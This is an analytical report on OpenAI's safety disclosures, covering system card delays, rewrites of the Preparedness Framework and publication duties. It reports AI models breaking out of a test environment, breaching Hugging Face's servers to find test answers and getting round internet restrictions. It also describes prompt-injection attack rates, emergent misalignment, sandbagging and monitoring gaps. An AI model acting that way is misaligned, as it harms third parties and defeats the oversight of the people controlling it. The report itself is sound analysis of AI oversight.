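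Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024, was "sad" that there was no system card or even a short account of red teaming. OpenAI had written that it would do "even more rigorous testing" in the following weeks, but Brundage couldn't tell from this whether outside red teaming had already happened. He agreed that releasing a product in stages has value, but said this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

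OpenAI's distinction makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but much less for severe risks, where one determined user could cause the harm and can easily pay $200. Mowshowitz made a similar point, though he thought the slow speed and the limit on requests probably kept the danger low. He also suspected that OpenAI had rushed the launch to compete with R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but stressed that nobody had confirmed this.

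As promised, OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, when Plus users got access. The card states that OpenAI ran a final round of tests before launch and did further human and automated testing before the wider release. If so, OpenAI had many of the results at launch on 2 February and could have published a short summary then.

The results would have been useful to Pro users straight away. Deep research reads web pages, which can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. OpenAI reports that one such attack, using images, succeeded 18.5% of the time before protections were added and 2.6% afterwards. It also warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests. Pro users had been giving the product their questions and files for 23 days before OpenAI published that warning.

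The table lists a gap of 0 days for o3 because OpenAI published the o3 card on the day it launched the model under its own name. But paying customers had already been using an early version in deep research for 73 days, and the deep research card was available for the last 50 of those days.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, together with two smaller versions, mini and nano, and sold all three only through the API. When TechCrunch asked about a safety report, OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card, Obsolete reported the next day.

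The label is hard to assess, because OpenAI didn't say how it decides what counts as a frontier model. Its launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, includes scores for its other models at the time. Two of the tests lead to different answers:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 49.3% | 77.2% |
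| o1, high setting | 41.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 38.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 46.0% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of these at programming but well behind the reasoning models in science. The science score is probably more relevant to biological weapons, which supports OpenAI, but the programming score is more relevant to hacking, which supports the critics. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI launched a stronger model, o3, with a system card. An attacker who wanted the most capable OpenAI model would then have had little reason to use GPT-4.1.

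Mowshowitz opened the safety section of *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025) with the line "This space intentionally left blank" because he had found no mention by OpenAI of any safety concern about the model. He accepted that GPT-4.1 added little risk, but argued that a cheaper and faster model can make some kinds of misuse profitable for the first time, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had applied its usual safeguards. He said he would have liked even one sentence confirming that OpenAI had run its tests and found nothing new.

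That is a modest request, and a full card may well have been excessive for GPT-4.1. But even a model that isn't the most capable can behave in new ways. Jan Betley, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, joked that GPT-4.1 was "much better than 4o at getting emergently misaligned". In emergent misalignment, a model given extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. This mattered to developers because they could give GPT-4.1 extra training themselves.

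Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main way of describing its safety tests. He added that they were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish them. Adler was speaking generally and did not claim that GPT-4.1 was dangerous.

OpenAI also previewed GPT-4.1 publicly for about two weeks before its launch, according to Willison. It appeared under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Users could not have looked up its safety record then, because they did not know which company had made it.

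On 14 May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's scores there were 0.99 on the standard test for refusing prohibited requests, 0.86 on a harder one and 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, it scored only 0.23, below o3 and the small GPT-4o mini. Developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for 30 days by then, and some might have added their own filters if they had known this result.

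OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub supplements its system cards. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explains that cards describe a model's safety at launch, while OpenAI meant the hub to give continuing updates. The hub covers false statements, harmful content, jailbreaks and how well a model follows instructions. That list doesn't include biological weapons or hacking, where the "frontier" label matters most.

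### Pro settings

OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for o3-pro in June 2025. This Pro setting runs o3 with much more computation per question. Because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3", OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card, published eight weeks earlier.

Brundage replied that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought OpenAI should say so if it had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results or was busy with other launches. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's scores next to o3's, since the extra computation had presumably changed the results.

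For GPT-5, OpenAI again relied on the standard model's results, except in biology, where it tested Pro separately. It released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 without giving either its own system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day as GPT-5.4 Pro, covers only the standard version. That version was the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI put in place safeguards against High ability in hacking.

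The case against testing a Pro setting separately is stronger than OpenAI's critics allow. A Pro setting adds no knowledge to the standard model, and a patient user can roughly imitate it by asking the standard model the same question many times. If OpenAI's tests of the standard model already account for such users, testing Pro separately adds little.

But that depends on how OpenAI ran the tests and how close the model was to a threshold. More computation might let a model pass a hacking exercise it narrowly failed, but probably not one it failed by a wide margin. OpenAI based its exception for GPT-5 in biology on this reasoning, which would also have applied to GPT-5.4 in any area where the standard model came close to the next threshold.

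Outside researchers accidentally ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology. The mistake cost them $6,000. They noticed that Pro did considerably better, but they could not compare their result with OpenAI's because OpenAI had published no safety results for Pro.

OpenAI moved closer to its critics' position in April 2026. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) still generally treats the standard model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tests Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards it needs. This is a sensible rule, though OpenAI decides when it applies. The card also covers both versions explicitly, so readers don't have to infer that one version's card applies to the other.

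### Counting from the broad release

Based on the distinction OpenAI drew in the deep research case, a launch can also be dated from the day a model reaches Plus users, free users or the API. A stricter definition excludes the API, so a model launches only when free or Plus users can use it in ChatGPT. The table shows the results under each definition, with a card published before launch counted as a gap of 0.

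| What counts as the launch | Releases | No card | Late card | Median gap where there is a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for any customers | 13 | 4 (31%) | 2 | 0 days |
| Access for Plus, free or API users | 13 | 4 (31%) | 1 | 0 days |
| Access for Plus or free users in ChatGPT | 11 | 2 (18%) | 1 | 0 days |

Switching from the first definition to the second changes only the gap for deep research, which falls from 23 days to 0. GPT-4o's system card is 87 days late under all three definitions because free users had the model from the start. This was OpenAI's longest delay, and it clearly failed the standard the company described in February 2025.

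The strictest definition of a launch excludes o3-pro and GPT-5.4 Pro because the Plus plan did not include them. It also moves GPT-4.1's launch to 14 May, the day the hub opened, but the model still has no system card. However, ignoring the API would be odd, since people can use it to build products for millions of others.

The share of models without a system card depends more on what counts as a card than on what counts as a launch. If the standard model's card covers its Pro setting and the hub's scores count as a card for GPT-4.1, only GPT-4 Turbo lacks one, and the share falls from 31% to 8% with no change to the launch dates.

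OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on the first day, although the model was initially available to fewer people than deep research, which had been open to anyone willing to pay $200. OpenAI could have argued, as it had for deep research, that a card wasn't due yet. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the model to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identified the first users as customers in a programme called Daybreak, with the Plus and Pro plans to follow.

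### Testing time

Publication dates show whether a card was late, but not whether OpenAI did the tests, when it did them or how thorough they were. In April 2025, just before OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and o3, the Financial Times reported on the testing itself. Its main finding, as summarised by Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, was that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. The Financial Times relied on eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

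The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a report that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and a few days testing o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and had too few resources. They thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI rejected this account. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it wasn't "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. The spokesperson also pointed to the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that day, but that policy doesn't show how long particular tests took.

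The report's claim that testing time has shrunk is credible, since it rests on accounts from eight people and OpenAI did not respond with dates of its own. But the comparison between GPT-4 and o3 exaggerates the change. OpenAI's six months on GPT-4 included training the model to be safer as well as testing it, whereas the few days for o3 cover only the time testers had. Some tests that needed people in 2022 could also run automatically by 2025, so a shorter period need not mean fewer tests. It does leave less time to follow up surprising results, which is harder to automate.

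The publication gap does not measure how long a model was tested. The gap for o3 is 0 days, but some of its testers said they had been rushed. The gap for deep research is 23 days, but OpenAI says it finished a round of tests before launch. A developer could also do better on this measure by publishing a thin card on launch day than by taking an extra month to write a thorough one.

OpenAI revises its system cards after publishing them, so the date on a card may not apply to all of its text. Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's account of what its alignment tests could not establish and clarified which of those tests it had built after training the model. Readers on the first day had the scores without these additions. A change log at the top of the card records what OpenAI changed and when.

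The web copy of the deep research card has no such log in its opening pages. It is dated 25 February 2025, but one of its tables lists the risk categories of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published seven weeks later. The text around the table introduces a list of risks and the measures against them, so this looks like a copying error from when OpenAI moved its cards to a new site. The error is harmless here, but it means a page dated launch day may differ from what users could read that day.

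## How the Preparedness Framework was rewritten

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for testing its models for severe risks and publishing the results. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December 2023. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025, one day after GPT-4.1 launched without a system card and one day before o3 launched with one.

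Both versions mainly govern what OpenAI does internally before it releases a dangerous model. Only a small part of each covers public disclosure, but that part affects which models get a system card and what goes into it.

### Four risks, four levels and a scorecard

In the beta, OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without help. It graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, for example, a model was graded low if its writing was about as convincing as a poor article, medium if it matched a typical newspaper opinion piece, high if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

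A scorecard would give each risk two grades, one for the model without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if the second grade was medium or below for every risk, and could continue developing one only if that grade was high or below for every risk. OpenAI (2025) repeated these rules on 7 February 2025 in an update for the Paris AI summit, less than ten weeks before replacing them.

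A Preparedness team would run the tests and report every month to OpenAI's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group would recommend what to do, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI specified that the group could not "filibuster", so leadership could act without it.

The beta has no clause on publishing results. The scorecard is one of its three main sections, so OpenAI probably meant the public to see it, but the printed version was only a template, with "X%" in place of real results. OpenAI promised to update the scorecard frequently but did not say where or when it would publish the updates. In practice, it published the grades in system cards, such as the one for o1. In the beta, OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the tests behind the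 grades "to ensure accurate reporting of results", as often as the advisory group decided.

### What OpenAI changed in version 2

| Subject | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
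| Condition for release | Medium or below with safeguards in place | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or below with safeguards in place | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Main internal documents | Scorecard and monthly report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
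| Publication | No clause | Results for "major deployments", with no deadline |
| Outside checks | Audits of the tests behind the scorecard | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | The same |

The two new reports are the core of the process, which runs as follows:

1. OpenAI puts each covered model through automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
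2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
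5. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI does not promise to publish either report. Outsiders get whatever it takes from them for the system card.

Five further risks became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, self-replication, nuclear and radiological weapons, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards.

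OpenAI rewrote the framework mainly because it expected its models to become dangerous enough that it would need rules for judging their safeguards as well as their abilities. Until then, the models had been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, so measuring their abilities was enough. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company also said that it was now improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. It dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

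Much of the rewrite makes sense. The beta framework measured safeguards by rerunning the same tests with them in place, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach". A model that refuses every question in a biology quiz gets a reassuring score, but that score is weak evidence of how the model will respond to someone who has spent a week looking for a jailbreak.

### Changes that narrowed what outsiders learn

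Dropping the low and medium levels removed information, even if it changed no decision. In the o1 card, OpenAI rated the model medium on biological weapons and low on hacking. Under version 2, both ratings would become "below High". Test scores in the cards partly make up for this, but readers now have to interpret them without OpenAI's own summary of how close a model is to being dangerous.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether rather than making it a research category. It argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also limited the tracked risks to harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for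 political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

That is a fair answer for ordinary propaganda, which people can expose and rebut, but not for the critical level of persuasion in the beta framework, at which a model could persuade almost anyone of anything. The people it persuaded would see nothing to remedy. OpenAI could have kept the category and set a higher threshold. Instead, it removed the category, so the framework no longer gives the company any reason to test for persuasion or publish the results. The number of severe risk categories in its system cards fell from four for o1 to three for GPT-5.

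A less visible change concerns fine-tuning, the extra training given to a finished model for a particular purpose. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. In version 2, it promises to test a model that hardly ever refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as something to do "if the weights will be released". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to narrowing the promise and to leaving this out of the list of changes at the back of the document. The nearest entry describes the new text as giving "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities.

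Adler was right that the duty had shrunk. Extra training on virology may give a model new abilities, and testing a model that doesn't refuse shows only the abilities it already has. OpenAI can reply that ordinary users can't retrain its models however they like, and that version 2 also covers any release that newly allows customers to fine-tune a model. But a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model freely, and OpenAI treats theft as a real danger in its own security rules.

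OpenAI also cut back its promise of audits, and the list of changes omits this too. Outside testing now happens if OpenAI decides that a release "warrants" it and if it is "available and feasible". OpenAI has kept inviting outside testers, as the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra cards show, but they look for dangers in the model. The beta's auditors would have checked whether OpenAI was reporting its results accurately.

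### Changes that widened it

Unlike the beta, Version 2 has a clause on publication. In it, OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked risk, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and anything else about the model that was decisive. For a model above the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to release information about safeguards. The GPT-5 card, with its long account of biological safeguards, roughly matches the clause.

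The clause sets no deadline, doesn't define "major deployments", and names nobody to enforce it. OpenAI may redact or summarise the results to protect intellectual property or safety. The blog post that accompanied version 2 is firmer about timing. In it, OpenAI promises to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it says it did for a list of earlier models. But that list includes GPT-4o and deep research, whose system cards came out well after launch.

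On the day OpenAI published this promise, a newsletter reported the company's reason for not giving GPT-4.1 a card: it was "not a frontier model". The exemption therefore broke no rule. Version 2 gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI can thus choose case by case which models its duty to publish covers. Such a duty is still better than none, because it obliges OpenAI to take a position that critics can dispute, as they could with its claim about GPT-4.1.

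Version 2 also promises public summaries of OpenAI's security audits, and of its work on the five research categories "where feasible", but gives no date for either.

### The rival-release clause

Version 2 allows OpenAI to change its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that changing its own requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

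The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's filters would prevent less harm if a rival released a model with no filters that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A determined user could switch to the rival's model, while OpenAI's filters would still block legitimate biologists. The argument against it is that every developer can reason the same way, so the least careful one ends up setting the standard for all. Being slightly more careful than a reckless rival is also a low standard, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that standard.

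The clause improves disclosure, at least on paper, because the beta did not require OpenAI to announce that it had relaxed its standards for competitive reasons. But under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models, as one factor in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to acknowledge that judgement publicly, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of what a competitor had done without invoking the clause.

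### Changes that only affect decisions inside the company

Other changes affect the board. In the beta, it would get the Preparedness team's monthly report and other documents "without needing to proactively ask". Version 2 drops the monthly report and lets the board's Safety and Security Committee require reports when it needs them. OpenAI's leadership used to consult the board when appointing the advisory group, and now appoints it alone. These changes make the board more dependent on knowing what to ask, although it can still reverse any decision.

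OpenAI also replaced its planned yearly safety drills with continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Employees gained the right to request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and were given a formal way to report violations of the framework. These changes may matter a great deal for safety, but they don't produce any documents that outsiders can read.

### What critics made of the two versions

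Zvi Mowshowitz had reviewed the beta in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023). He was "very happy" that it existed and found it better than expected, but he thought parts of it were vague and the critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements.

Version 2 addresses the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about thresholds. OpenAI made the Critical threshold for hacking easier to reach. A model used to need working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", and now needs them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI made the threshold for AI research harder to reach. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully on its own, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the computation needed for training. Now it must be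 a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, the example OpenAI gives, about three generations could appear before a model met the second test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He thought its reasoning about how tests and safeguards fit together was clearer. He also welcomed its attention to misalignment in models OpenAI uses internally, meaning the risk that a model itself pursues harmful goals. He found it "extremely frustrating" that the beta had only one sentence on alignment. His main objection was that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't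 much of a commitment".

That objection concerns the main weakness of the text. OpenAI lists possible safeguards at length in an appendix but says they are illustrations, not a checklist. It sets no number or standard of proof for "sufficiently minimize." An outsider who read a model's whole Safeguards Report would still struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its rule.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined version 2 more systematically. It used a method from the study of how objects shape what people do with them, in which a speed bump "requests" that drivers slow down and a locked gate "refuses" to let them through. The paper coded what version 2 demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. It also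 compared the framework's scope with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT.

They found that the framework requests, but does not require, evaluation in three of the 24 kinds of risk and research in three more. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, controls its resources and can reject or bypass its advice. The clearest restriction they found is on the advisory group, which cannot block the leadership.

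Coggins and colleagues' coding is useful because it separates promises from permissions, but their main finding follows partly from their method. They reason that the framework can't compel anyone because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything. Because OpenAI deleted the word "medium", they also conclude that version 2 "encourages" the release of models at that level. But the beta had permitted the same releases, including o1's.

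They acknowledge that they studied only version 2, so they can't show whether it is weaker than the beta. The clause about filibustering that they rely heavily on was already there in 2023. They also count Altman, the chief executive, as a leader of the board's safety committee, citing the May 2024 notice that founded it, but he left it later that year. Their point about how much the framework leaves to one person doesn't depend on that detail.

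### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which had no part in the breach, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The public learned of the two matters over seven weeks:

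| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes its report on the incident, and OpenAI adds seven points to its own account |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes pauses in training and says it will revise the framework |
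| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the breach; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with a system card |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day. But one of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not see the significance of the agents' behaviour. Outsiders know about this missed warning only because OpenAI reported it.

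The early disclosure was also less accurate than the later ones. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. By 26 August, it was attributing most of the activity to the prototype, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. A first account written after one day usually contains such errors, but waiting five weeks for a correct one would have been worse.

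OpenAI disclosed details of the incident in stages. At a press event two days after the first announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, saying the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI responded by promising a technical report but gave no date. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report, OpenAI contributed a list of seven bullet points, Fortune (2026) noted, although it had also helped with the longer document. The full report came 36 days after the first announcement.

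The framework's publication clause did not clearly require any of this. The clause covers major deployments, and the prototype was a research model that never went to customers. OpenAI's models did the damage during an internal test with reduced safeguards, and version 2 has security rules for that stage but none about telling the public. The breach also bore out Stein-Perlman's worry about safeguards against misalignment, because the models got round one of the examples in the framework's appendix, "limiting internet access".

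### The notices about Astra

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It also gave the news to Axios, which published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Users had 27 days' notice before the release. For GPT-5, OpenAI had warned in general terms that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, but the rating appeared in the system card on launch day.

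The notice was partly advertising, since a company can benefit from announcing that its next model is dangerously good at something. But OpenAI also delayed some of its own training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. System cards rarely contain such information, because they describe a finished model rather than the laboratory that trained it.

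By 1 September, OpenAI had firmer evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and taken control of the computer. It had also found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. This evidence might not have been enough under the beta's wording about "all software projects", although both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on its own.

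It is harder to establish whether OpenAI followed its own framework. For a Critical model, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" that are good enough. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. It complied if the controls it listed on 7 August count as the specified standard, but if the standard should have been more complete, it arguably should have stopped all work on Astra. The framework doesn't settle this, because its example safeguards cover only the High level.

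OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It had not promised to do so, and it released Astra without an update. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for Critical safeguards against which to compare Astra's. They learned, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not what percentage OpenAI would have considered too low.

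### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On 17 August, between the two Astra notices, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

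The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing Constantin's article. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

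Both accounts say that different people lead the work on different risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks. That would matter because a model's skills can combine. For example, a model that hacks well can also disable the monitoring that guards against its other abilities. OpenAI replies that Jain sees all the risks. Outsiders can't judge whether one executive with many other duties can adequately replace a dedicated group, or whether the group was ever replaced at all.

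The 2026 reorganisation broke no published rule. In the beta framework, OpenAI had made the Preparedness team one of five main elements and listed its duties. Version 2, from 2025, assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board's committee, but lists none for a Preparedness team. OpenAI had therefore already removed the text that would have made such a reorganisation a public matter.

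### The revision that OpenAI has announced

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards "across training and deployment", and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. It gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

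The announcement was a change of direction. In version 2, OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. The first year ended in April 2026 without a new version, though a review that changed nothing would have kept the promise. In a separate document published in May to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

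OpenAI had not published a version 3 by early December 2026. The closest thing is *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI web page from 18 November that describes safeguards during research, internal use and public release. One section covers both responding to incidents and disclosing them. Version 2 has rules for responding to security incidents but no clause on telling the public about them. OpenAI did not present the page as a new version of the framework, so the April 2025 publication rule remains in force.

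## Promises and legal duties to publish

OpenAI has to publish certain documents under its own framework, promises that governments have secured from it since 2023, and laws that have applied since 2025. A missing document is a breach only if one of these rules covered that model at the time.

Before July 2023, no law or promise to a government required OpenAI to publish details of its models. It therefore broke no such promise when it left GPT-3.5 undocumented in 2022 or withheld GPT-4's details in March 2023. In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent to a US agency that June, OpenAI listed system cards among its "current approaches" but did not commit to continuing them.

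| From | Rule | Force | What OpenAI has to publish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Voluntary | A report on each "significant" new model beyond the industry frontier | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary | A safety framework, and how OpenAI applies it | February 2025 for the framework |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is law; the Code is voluntary | A summary of training data; sometimes a summary of safety reports | At release for the training data |
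| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Law | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | At or before deployment for the report |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary | A roadmap for safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Law | A safety framework | – |

Hardly any of these promises and duties concern how the models are built. The EU summary must give broad facts about training data, but no rule in the table requires OpenAI to publish a model's parameter count, layer design, compute or hardware, so withholding them has been legal throughout.

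### The White House commitments of July 2023

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), OpenAI and six other companies promised the Biden administration that they would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

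The commitments don't define "significant" or set a deadline. GPT-4o's system card came out 87 days after launch, which was late by OpenAI's own standard but didn't break the commitments.

The scope clause is a bigger loophole. It limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than any "currently released", including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. But "current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, every model better than GPT-4 needs a report, including many cheap ones today. If it means the day of release, a developer that stays slightly behind its rivals never has to publish a report, however dangerous its models become.

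The second reading fits the words better, because the frontier changes over time. Even on that reading, GPT-4 Turbo is a problem for OpenAI. The company launched it less than four months after making the promise and advertised it as more capable than GPT-4, which was on the White House's list of frontier models. OpenAI could reply that an improved GPT-4 was not a "significant" release. Still, of all OpenAI's missing cards, the one for GPT-4 Turbo looks most like a broken promise to the White House.

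The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 replaced the commitments in January 2026, although that law doesn't cover fairness and bias.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies, again including OpenAI, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Their main promise on publication was that each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not yet published one would do so before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI had already published the beta version of its framework, called the Preparedness Framework.

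The companies also promised to tell the public how they carried out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they would share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Each company decides for itself whether the benefit justifies revealing its secrets, and nothing requires it to publish a report for each model.

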